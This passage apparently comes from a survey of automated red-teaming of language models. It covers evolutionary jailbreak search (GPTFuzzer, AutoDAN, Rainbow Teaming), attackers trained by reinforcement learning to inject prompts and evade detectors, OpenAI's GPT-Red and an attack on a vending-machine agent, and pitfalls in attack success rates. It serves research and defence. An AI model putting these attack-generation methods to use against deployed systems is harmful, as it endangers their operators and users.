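In the refund test, one message might complain that the parcel arrived late and get a rating of 4. Another might ask for the return period in a single line and get a 3. Their offspring does both. The one-line limit leaves the chatbot no room to add "in some cases", and the judge rates its reply 7. Random search would have needed many lucky changes in a row to reach this message from either parent.

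The kind of mutation affects which inputs the search can find. A random character change can turn "refund" into "refxnd", but it will almost never turn a complaint about a late parcel into a question about a gift. A language model can make that change and still produce a sensible sentence. In *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), using language-model rewriting instead of synonym replacement raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 41.5% to 56.2%.

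Small changes to a prompt can work better than large ones, though. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell had a language model apply a dozen kinds of change to prompts meant to draw toxic replies. Small changes, such as replacing a word or adding a negation, gave the most reliable gains. Rewriting the whole prompt led to more refusals and more erratic scores.

### Fuzzing and GPTFuzzer

Software testers have long used a similar method called fuzzing. They randomly change sample inputs, called seeds, and run the program on the results. They add an input to the seeds if it crashes the program or makes it run code that no earlier input had reached.

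*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 handwritten templates from the internet, each with a blank for the request. Fuzzers usually flip bits or move bytes, which turns a sentence into nonsense, so GPTFuzzer uses a language model to mutate the templates. The model can write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten the template or rephrase it. The program fills in the blank, sends the prompt, and keeps the new template if the judge marks the response as a failure.

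The program also has to choose which seed to change next. If it always picks the most successful one, the pool fills up with that seed's descendants. A standard formula balances success against neglect:

$$\text{score} = \bar r + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the seed's average success so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has chosen it, $N$ is the total number of rounds, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. With $N = 100$ and $c = 0.5$, a seed that has averaged 0.5 after being chosen 49 times scores 0.71, while one that has averaged 0.1 after being chosen 3 times scores 0.86, so the program chooses the second seed next.

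Yu and colleagues modified this rule so that the program sometimes returns to older templates and gives less credit to long lines of descent. They tested it on Llama-2-7B with 100 questions and 50,000 queries. With the change, the best single template worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% under the original rule and 37% when the program chose seeds at random. They tried each new template on all 100 questions, so the 50,000 queries covered only 500 templates.

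Success also depended heavily on the starting seeds. For 46 of the questions, none of the 77 templates had worked, so Yu and colleagues attacked each of these questions separately with up to 500 queries. GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started with the five best templates, after 22 queries on average, and on 21 when it started with the 47 templates that had never worked on this model.

### AutoDAN

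AutoDAN also begins with handwritten prompts, but its fitness score is the log probability of a compliant opening to the target's response, the same quantity that GCG optimizes. It therefore needs the target's output probabilities, while GPTFuzzer needs only text. With this score, AutoDAN can rank prompts by how close they came to working, even when the target refuses all of them.

It carries the best prompts over unchanged and picks the other parents with probability

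$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $S_i$ is the score of prompt $i$. Three prompts with scores of −4, −5 and −6 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Crossover exchanges whole sentences. AutoDAN also rates individual words by the average score of the prompts that contain them, then substitutes highly rated words for near-synonyms in other prompts. Without this second level, the search got stuck early.

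On 520 harmful requests, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-2-7B 60.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for GCG. Its prompts were also readable. A filter for improbable text reduced GCG's success on this model to zero but left AutoDAN's unchanged. However, Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and report that AutoDAN does poorly when those instructions are strict.

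### An archive with a place for each kind of attack

A plain genetic search tends to end up with many versions of one idea. Early versions of ToxSearch had a fixed-size population that soon converged on a single topic and never elicited a toxic reply. Shelar and Desell fixed this by letting the population grow.

Quality-diversity search uses selection rules that keep the prompts varied. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, comes from a 2015 paper by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. The tester divides the possible prompts into a grid, called the archive, and each cell holds the best prompt of its kind. A new prompt competes only with the prompt already in its cell.

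For the refund chatbot, the grid might have three topics and three styles. The numbers are the judge's ratings from 0 to 10, and the arrows show what changes in the next round:

| | Plain question | Claim that a manager approved it | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | 1 | 6 → 8 | 3 |
| Where the refund goes | 1 | 4 | empty → 2 |
| Damaged goods | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In that round, the tester produces nine new messages. Eight claim that a manager approved a late return, and their ratings range from 6 to 8. The ninth describes a hypothetical customer who wants the refund on a different card, and its rating is 2.

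A plain genetic search that selects the nine highest-rated messages would keep the eight new claims and the old one rated 6, all about a manager and a late return. MAP-Elites keeps only the best of these nine, even though several of the others have higher ratings than anything elsewhere in the grid. It also keeps the hypothetical message, because that message's cell was empty.

That message may turn out to be valuable. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the whole archive, so it is as likely to pick this message as the one rated 8. After a few mutations, one of its descendants might get the chatbot to promise a refund to any card the customer names. If the shop tells the chatbot to ignore claims about managers, the plain search may have no working messages left, while the archive still has six messages of other kinds.

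### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search to find attacks on language models. Their main archive had 100 cells, for ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. Each round works like this:

1. **Choose.** Pick a parent prompt at random and a cell for its offspring, favoring cells with low scores.
2. **Rewrite.** A language model changes the prompt once to fit the cell's kind of harm and once to fit its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent.
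3. **Compare.** The target answers, and a judge decides whether this reply or the reply to the cell's current occupant is more harmful. The winner gets the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 98% against Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. These percentages are shares of cells, so they can't be compared with success rates on a list of requests. The search did worse when it could rewrite prompts only within their own cells, which suggests that an attack of one kind is often a good starting point for another.

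The search can fill every cell without producing varied prompts. Without the similarity filter, it put nearly the same text in many cells. The success rate on Llama-2-7B rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

A static test can miss many of a model's weaknesses. After further training on some of the archive's prompts, Llama-2-7B failed on only 0.3% of the held-out ones, but a new search against the retrained model still succeeded in 39% of the cells.

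### Larger archives and later models

Rainbow Teaming keeps only the winning prompt in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold any number of prompts, provided that a safety classifier gives the reply to each one at least about a 60% chance of being unsafe. Against four open models, 1,000 rounds produced between 6,370 and 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for the original method.

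For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues also took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. On Llama-3.1-8B, 82% to 90% of these prompts worked, depending on the starting data, compared with 36% to 47% for Rainbow Teaming. The two sets were about equally varied. The team did not measure variety across the full collections, so the thousands of extra prompts may include many near-duplicates.

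RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across twelve target models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, averaged 77.2%. Almost all of this difference comes from Llama-2-7B, on which RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. On the two commercial models, RainbowPlus reached 29.0% with GPT-4o mini and 6.0% with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with AutoDAN-Turbo's 20.5% on the latter.

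The same comparison lists the original AutoDAN at 0.5% on Llama-2-7B, far below the 60.8% reported in the original paper. The two evaluations used different requests, and a stricter system prompt may also have contributed to the gap.

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, searched over combinations of ready-made parts instead of free text. The archive had six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of length, for a total of 216 cells. Each search had 30 rounds with 30 prompts, or 20 rounds for the open model. The judge looked for refusal phrases and gave a score from 0 for refusal to 1 for compliance:

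| Target | Highest score | Strategies with a score of at least 0.8, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2 (open, no dedicated safety training) | 1.0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini were both vulnerable to one strategy, and each was also vulnerable to one that the other resisted. A single success rate would not have shown this pattern. However, it is unclear what a score of 0.8 means, because the description of the search allows only 0, 0.4 and 1. The test request was also a placeholder with no specific harmful content, and the commercial models were already old.

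The searches filled only 36 of the 216 cells. This may be due more to the grid's design than to the models, because the strategy and encoding largely determine a prompt's length, and some combinations may be impossible.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with other methods on the same grid. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, PAIR 61%, TAP 42%, GCG 7% and random search 5%. In another comparison, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites 227, but 146 of MAP-Elites' cells counted as vulnerable, against 73 of PAIR's. An archive may therefore help more with finding distinct failures than with trying distinct prompts. Against GPT-5-Mini, no method found a vulnerable cell, even with 15,000 queries.

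### Evolutionary tests of agents

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) describes an evolutionary test for AI agents. The test draws on more than 128,000 adversarial prompts and 50,000 ordinary requests, grouped by similarity. A score from 0 to 100 determines the next step. The program moves to a different group if the score is below 50, tries similar prompts if it is between 50 and 80, and mutates the current prompt if it is 80 or higher. At 100, it moves on instead, because it has already found a serious failure there.

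Like the legitimate tasks in *TACT-Bench*, the ordinary requests reveal when an agent refuses everything. An agent that always refused scored 4.5 on the adversarial prompts, where lower is better, but 79.9 on the ordinary ones.

In a ten-step comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method, which combines mutation with moving between existing prompts, averaged 79.8 and reached 100 three times. Mutation alone averaged 54.8, and moving between prompts alone averaged 42.9. Pai and colleagues report only one run of each version, so this is thin evidence that combining the two helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the mutations and served as the judge, so the judge may have shared the target's blind spots.

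*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents, using an archive of 64 prompts and nine target models. It distinguishes attacks that an agent carried out in full from those it only partly completed. A simpler evolutionary search also filled much of the archive, but mostly with partly completed attacks.

### Evolving the whole workflow

The search can also improve the methods that generate prompts. *Claudini*'s agents rewrote a token search, and *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolved entire testing workflows, which are programs that determine which models to call, what feedback to pass on and when to stop. One workflow for the refund test might write ten messages and refine the best. Another might ask the attacker model to explain each failure before it tries again, and a third could combine the two.

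AgenticRed starts with an archive of two known workflows and their success rates. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new workflows. The program tries them on a small set of requests, then runs the best one on a larger set and adds it to the archive. Later generations also receive a record of failed and successful prompts.

Yuan and colleagues evolved workflows against three small open models, then ran the resulting workflows on commercial and larger open models without changing them. These are success rates on HarmBench, next to the best rival in the same comparison:

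| Target | AgenticRed | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 47.5% |

The search took six generations or fewer on the first three models. On the other five, AgenticRed led the best competing method by 12.5 points on GPT-5.2 and by less than 5 points on three more, but it trailed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper also gives a second figure of 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

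The method relied on human work and a capable model. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting workflows, progress stopped after the second generation. Results were clearly worse when they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1. The designs were also repetitive. In the run against Llama-2-7B, all ten generations used attack templates and included their own mutation and crossover. Yuan and colleagues call this mode collapse and attribute it to GPT-5's training on existing research.

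### Flat scores, judge errors and fixed grids

Evolutionary search makes no progress when every prompt gets the same score. In Mitra's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies were neither clear refusals nor compliance, so the best prompt for every strategy scored 0.4 and the scores couldn't guide the search. A judge with a finer scoring scale might have ranked those replies, so Mitra doesn't treat the result as proof that the model would withstand a larger search.

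Selection also amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge mislabels 1 in 100 harmless replies as failures, and the search tries 100 prompts for a cell where the target never fails. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge mislabels at least one reply is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The search then keeps the prompt behind that reply in the archive and uses it as a parent.

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. GPTFuzzer's judge was a small classifier trained on 80% of 7,700 hand-labeled replies. On the other 20%, it was 96% accurate, compared with 71% for a list of refusal phrases, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless replies. At that rate, 500 queries would almost certainly have produced a false success, yet 25 questions went through 500 queries without any success. The judge evidently made far fewer mistakes on those replies, perhaps because most were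 plain refusals. Mistakes are probably more common on borderline replies, which a search moves towards as its scores rise.

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al.) provides direct evidence of the problem. When it replaced the comparison of two replies with a score from the safety classifier Llama Guard, the success rate rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4. In a separate test on cybersecurity, the automatic judge counted every prompt in the archive as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target model.

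AgenticRed's results held up better under human review. In a sample of 200 replies, the majority verdict of human raters differed from the judge's on about 9% of the replies it had counted as successes. But the judge also flagged a quarter of the replies that the raters considered safe.

A tester should use one judge to guide the search and another to count the successes, and have people read a sample. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) instead uses a single 8-billion-parameter judge for both, which makes the scoring consistent but leaves the judge's errors in the final success rates.

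These methods need many queries, which limits where they are practical. Rainbow Teaming ran 2,000 rounds, each with a batch of prompts, so filling 100 cells took tens of thousands of prompts. A developer can run that many against its own model, but an outside tester who sent as many to a shop's chatbot would probably lose access before finishing.

An archive can protect only the differences that its axes represent. If the refund grid has no column for language, a message in Spanish competes with English ones and may disappear. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This allows for kinds of attack that nobody listed in advance, but the tester has no empty cells to show which kinds the search has missed.

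## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, whereas an evolutionary search produces a collection of prompts and leaves the language model that rewrites them unchanged. After each batch of attempts, a training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make it more likely to write messages like the ones that worked. If an attacker gets the refund chatbot to misstate the return period by telling stories about late parcels, it will be more likely to start with one when its next goal is a refund to a different card.

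Most of the cost comes before the first useful attack, as it did for Climbing the Hill, the trained attacker in the AutoPI comparison.

### The first trained attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. At first the researchers simply prompted Gopher for questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

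They next trained the attacker to imitate those 18,444 questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply with $r = 0.5$ gave a reward of 0.7, and one with $r = 0.99$ gave 4.6. Training raised the share of offensive replies to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

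To limit this, the training penalized the attacker for moving too far from the starting model (a KL penalty). The 40% came from the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues tried. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human testers. The humans' questions were themselves offensive more often (36%, against at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning), which suggests that people and trained attackers find different failures.

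### One training step

Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same goal. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used it to train RL-Hammer, an attacker for indirect prompt injection. For the refund chatbot, one step would look like this:

1. The attacker writes eight different messages for one goal, such as getting the chatbot to say that returns are open for 60 days.
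2. The chatbot answers each message, and the judge gives a reward of 1 for a failure by the chatbot and 0 for a correct answer.
3. The program calculates an advantage for each message, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The program raises the probability of the tokens in messages with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, with a cap on how much one update can change.

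The advantage of message $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of the eight messages succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights than a common one.

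When all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing.

### When every attempt fails

Against a well-defended target, nearly every group of messages fails completely. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success, and the tester will send about 1,000 messages before the attacker learns anything. Successes are even rarer in prompt injection, because the attack usually works only if the agent performs one exact action. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) points out that random attempts almost never achieve this.

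Wen and colleagues saw this when plain GRPO reached about 60% success against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but stayed near zero against commercial or defended models. Training on an easy target first did not help, because the attacker learned tricks that worked only on that target. Training on an easy and a hard target at the same time, with partial credit, did work. A message scores 1 if it succeeds against both, $\alpha$ if it succeeds against only the hard one, $1-\alpha$ if it succeeds against only the easy one, and 0 otherwise.

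Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.75. In a group of eight messages, one fools both targets, one fools only the easy target, and six fool neither. Their respective advantages are +2.56, +0.28 and −0.47. The attacker learns from the second message, but much more from the first. If no message had fooled the hard target, the partial credit would still have provided a training signal.

On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. No untrained method in the comparison exceeded 3% on any of these models. Newer models have since replaced all three, and InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the agent has only two tools, one of which is the tool the attacker wants it to use.

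On the more realistic AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the shortfall was due to the agents' limited abilities. When the researchers gave them the same instructions openly, as the user's own request, GPT-4o completed only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

Other teams deal with rare successes differently. Chen and colleagues add a reward based on how well an attack compares with the best one so far, so some failed attacks score higher than others. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes a three-stage curriculum that starts with imitation, then encourages variety in a warm-up, and finally concentrates on stronger attacks. *PISmith* (2026) argues that RL-Hammer's second target adds overhead without solving the underlying problem, and reports that RL-Hammer still falls short on difficult benchmarks.

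RL-Hammer sends about 99,000 messages to each target, because it makes 40 passes through 310 training goals and sends eight messages per goal on each pass. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an outside tester might lose access long before sending that many.

### Mode collapse

The attacker that kept generating questions about invisibility is an early example of mode collapse, in which an attacker repeats one successful attack instead of finding others. This follows from the objective, because if one message succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the attacker earns the highest average reward by always sending the first. RL-Hammer's attackers often put the same sentences before and after every goal. Wen and colleagues note that one could then discard the attacker and keep only the sentences.

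This is a serious weakness for developers, because an attack that succeeds 98% of the time with a single trick helps them find one problem to fix but few of the others.

The most direct way to keep an attacker from repeating itself is to reward variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a bonus for randomness and another for messages that differ from earlier ones. The second bonus shrinks each time the attacker repeats itself, so an old attack gradually comes to bring less reward than a new one.

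Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, get much of the variety in their attacks by varying the attacker's goals. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. For example, if the goal is to make a chatbot encourage daily exercise, the test is whether the reply does so. An attacker that elicits the same bad reply every time will fail most of these tests.

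Their attacker also makes several attempts in a row at each goal. It sees its previous attempts and gets a higher reward if the new one differs from them in style. To measure style, the researchers represent each attack as a list of numbers and remove the part that reflects its goal. Otherwise, the same trick would look new whenever the topic changed.

Some methods multiply the separate rewards instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.95 for success and 0.05 for novelty has a sum of 1.00, which is higher than the 0.90 of an attack that scores 0.45 on both. But its product is only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the balanced attack.

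The table gives their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time. A higher diversity score means more varied attacks:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
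| Generated goals, several attempts, reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method's success rate is 17 points lower, but its attacks are much more varied. However, the success rate counts any reply that a general moderation filter flagged as unsafe, and the attackers had mostly learned to trigger that filter without meeting the specific goals. When Beutel and colleagues applied the test for each specific goal, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the multi-step versions only 3%.

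The method did better on indirect prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. Training raised the success rate from 2% to 35%, or to 42% with a diversity reward that did not focus on style.

Wen and colleagues tried four diversity rewards on RL-Hammer, and the attackers satisfied all of them with superficial edits. When the reward measured overlap in wording, the attacker varied its capitalization and swapped words. The overlap score fell from 0.56 to 0.02, while the success rate stayed at 100%. When the reward measured similarity of meaning, the attacker put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection. Beutel and colleagues noticed that curiosity rewards similarly produced attacks that scored as fairly diverse but looked much alike to a human reader.

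I would therefore not accept a diversity score as evidence of variety if the attacker was trained to maximize that score. Reading a sample of the attacks is a better check. Wen and colleagues also found that separate training runs often settled on different tricks, so training several attackers may produce more real variety than adding a diversity reward to one.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

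With a generative flow network (GFlowNet) objective, the attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 3 and 1, the attacker is trained to write them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning moves towards always writing the one with the highest reward.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way by minimising

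$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,p(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $R(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts. The loss is zero when $p(x) = R(x)/Z$. In the example, $Z$ is 8. If the attacker writes the first prompt only 25% of the time, $Z\,p(x)$ is 2 when it should be 4, so training raises the probability.

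The reward combines the judge's probability that the reply is toxic with how natural the prompt sounds. The toxicity probability is raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting called the temperature, so a lower $\beta$ makes the attacker prefer the most effective prompts more strongly and makes its prompts less varied. If two equally natural prompts have toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker should write the first three times as often as the second when $\beta$ is 1, and about 59,000 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.1.

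Because this setting is hard to get right, Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They collected all the natural-sounding, effective prompts from the first stage and trained the original model to imitate them, giving each the same weight. With Llama-2-7B as the target, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

The benefit was clearest when prompts from attackers trained against Gemma-2B, a small Google model, were tried on ten other models. With plain reinforcement learning, 98% of the prompts succeeded on Gemma-2B, 91% on Mistral-7B and none on the other nine. With the two-stage GFlowNet, 85% succeeded on Gemma-2B and between 23% and 77% on the others. Without the second stage, only 12% succeeded on Gemma-2B.

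An attacker trained with novelty rewards found no effective prompts in this experiment, although curiosity rewards had averaged 69% in the test by Beutel and colleagues. Neither result is a reliable measure of how well such rewards can work, because both teams were testing a competitor's idea and the three training runs by Beutel and colleagues varied widely.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage method to newer small models. Against Gemma-3-4B, the success rate rose from 8% after imitation training alone to 79%, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. English attacks remained highly successful against the larger Gemma-3-12B, but Turkish attacks, which were more similar to one another, became much less successful.

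GFlowNets can collapse too. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNet training is often unstable, and that the noisy rewards in this kind of testing make collapse more likely. The paper's version compares prompts in pairs. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total reward is, so the program no longer has to estimate $Z$.

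### Goals that were not in the training

A tester would like an attacker that works on new goals without more training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on some of the goals in garak and tested it on others.

For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and criteria for judging the reply. The attacker turned these ideas into messages and learned through GRPO. It received a low reward for unusable output, a slightly higher one for a usable attack that failed, and a high one for a success. The researchers used garak's own detectors only to score the unseen goals, not during training.

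The trained attackers did better than the original Qwen3-8B on both familiar and unseen goals, even though the original received the same detailed instructions. This is good evidence that the skill of turning an idea into a working message carries over to unseen goals, but weaker evidence that the attackers can invent techniques, because the larger model also supplied the disguises for those goals.

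### GPT-Red

The largest published project of this kind is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started with GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The method is self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Each round works as follows:

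1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or working on code, and one of many defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
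6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task. A defender therefore gains nothing by refusing to work.
7. The program updates the weights of both.

The rules in the fourth step come from a threat model for each environment. GPT-Red can usually change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go, and it can query the defender only a limited number of times. In the refund chatbot example, the attacker might be able to rewrite one product review but not the shop's instructions.

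Training against many defenders was the main protection against mode collapse. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a later experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. One type of attack that emerged during training imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning.

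OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, compares the attacker GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a 2025 prompt injection competition. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios.

Some of this lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same kind of access, so the training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

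OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In the price attack, GPT-Red impersonated a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

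GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resists them far better:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | About 4% succeeded, compared with about 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
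| Held-out sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The 4% in the second row is a share of attempts, while the 84% on GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two aren't comparable. The last row is the least favorable result and probably the most informative, because its tests differ by design from the training. Scoring errors and ambiguous cases lower the figures somewhat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise notes that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

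GPT-Red's low success rates are also weaker evidence of GPT-5.6's robustness than an unrelated attacker's would be, because GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks in GPT-Red's style. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

### Keeping strong attackers private

A trained attacker is a hazard because anyone with a copy can easily produce new attacks. Lee and colleagues warn that people could misuse theirs against commercial models on a large scale. Prompts from an attacker they trained on Llama-2-7B worked on GPT-4o 65% of the time. Training can also teach an attacker to avoid detection. When Wen and colleagues added a detector's output to RL-Hammer's reward, all four detectors in their test missed every attack, and the attacks still succeeded 97% of the time.

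OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases, so that outsiders cannot use the malicious skills it learned in training. This seems justified for a model that can break nearly every system it trained against. But it also prevents other researchers from checking the 84% figure or running GPT-Red on other companies' models.

The method is public even when a particular model is kept secret. Lee et al. and Wen et al. have published their code, and Padmakumar et al. showed that an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training can become an effective attacker. Outside researchers already use such tools to test defenses. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of a defense against prompt injection, trained a new RL-Hammer attacker for each model it compared, using five graphics processors.

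## What an attack success rate does and does not measure

RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of InjecAgent's test cases but only 51% of AgentDojo's. An attack success rate depends on the target, the attacker, the budget of attempts, the set of goals and the judge, so it does not measure the target or the attacker alone. Two rates allow a fair comparison of two attackers, or of two targets, only if the other four factors are the same.

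An attack's success rate can fall sharply when the target model changes. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriGrey, an attack that rewrites its injections according to which tools the agent calls. On AgentDojo, VeriGrey succeeded 67.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most 0.7% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two rates were calculated differently, so the true drop may be smaller, but the older rate is clearly a poor guide to how well the attack works on the newer model.

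### One reply against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing the success rates of attacks that got different numbers of tries to preferring a new drug because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. The paper found such a comparison in a well-known study of jailbreaks on Llama-2-13B. The study reported 89% success for Generation Exploitation, which repeats a request under many sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge, while GCG got one reply per request. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time.

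Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, and a higher temperature changes these chances to 38% and 2%. The average is still 20%, but the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries rises from 50% to 81%.

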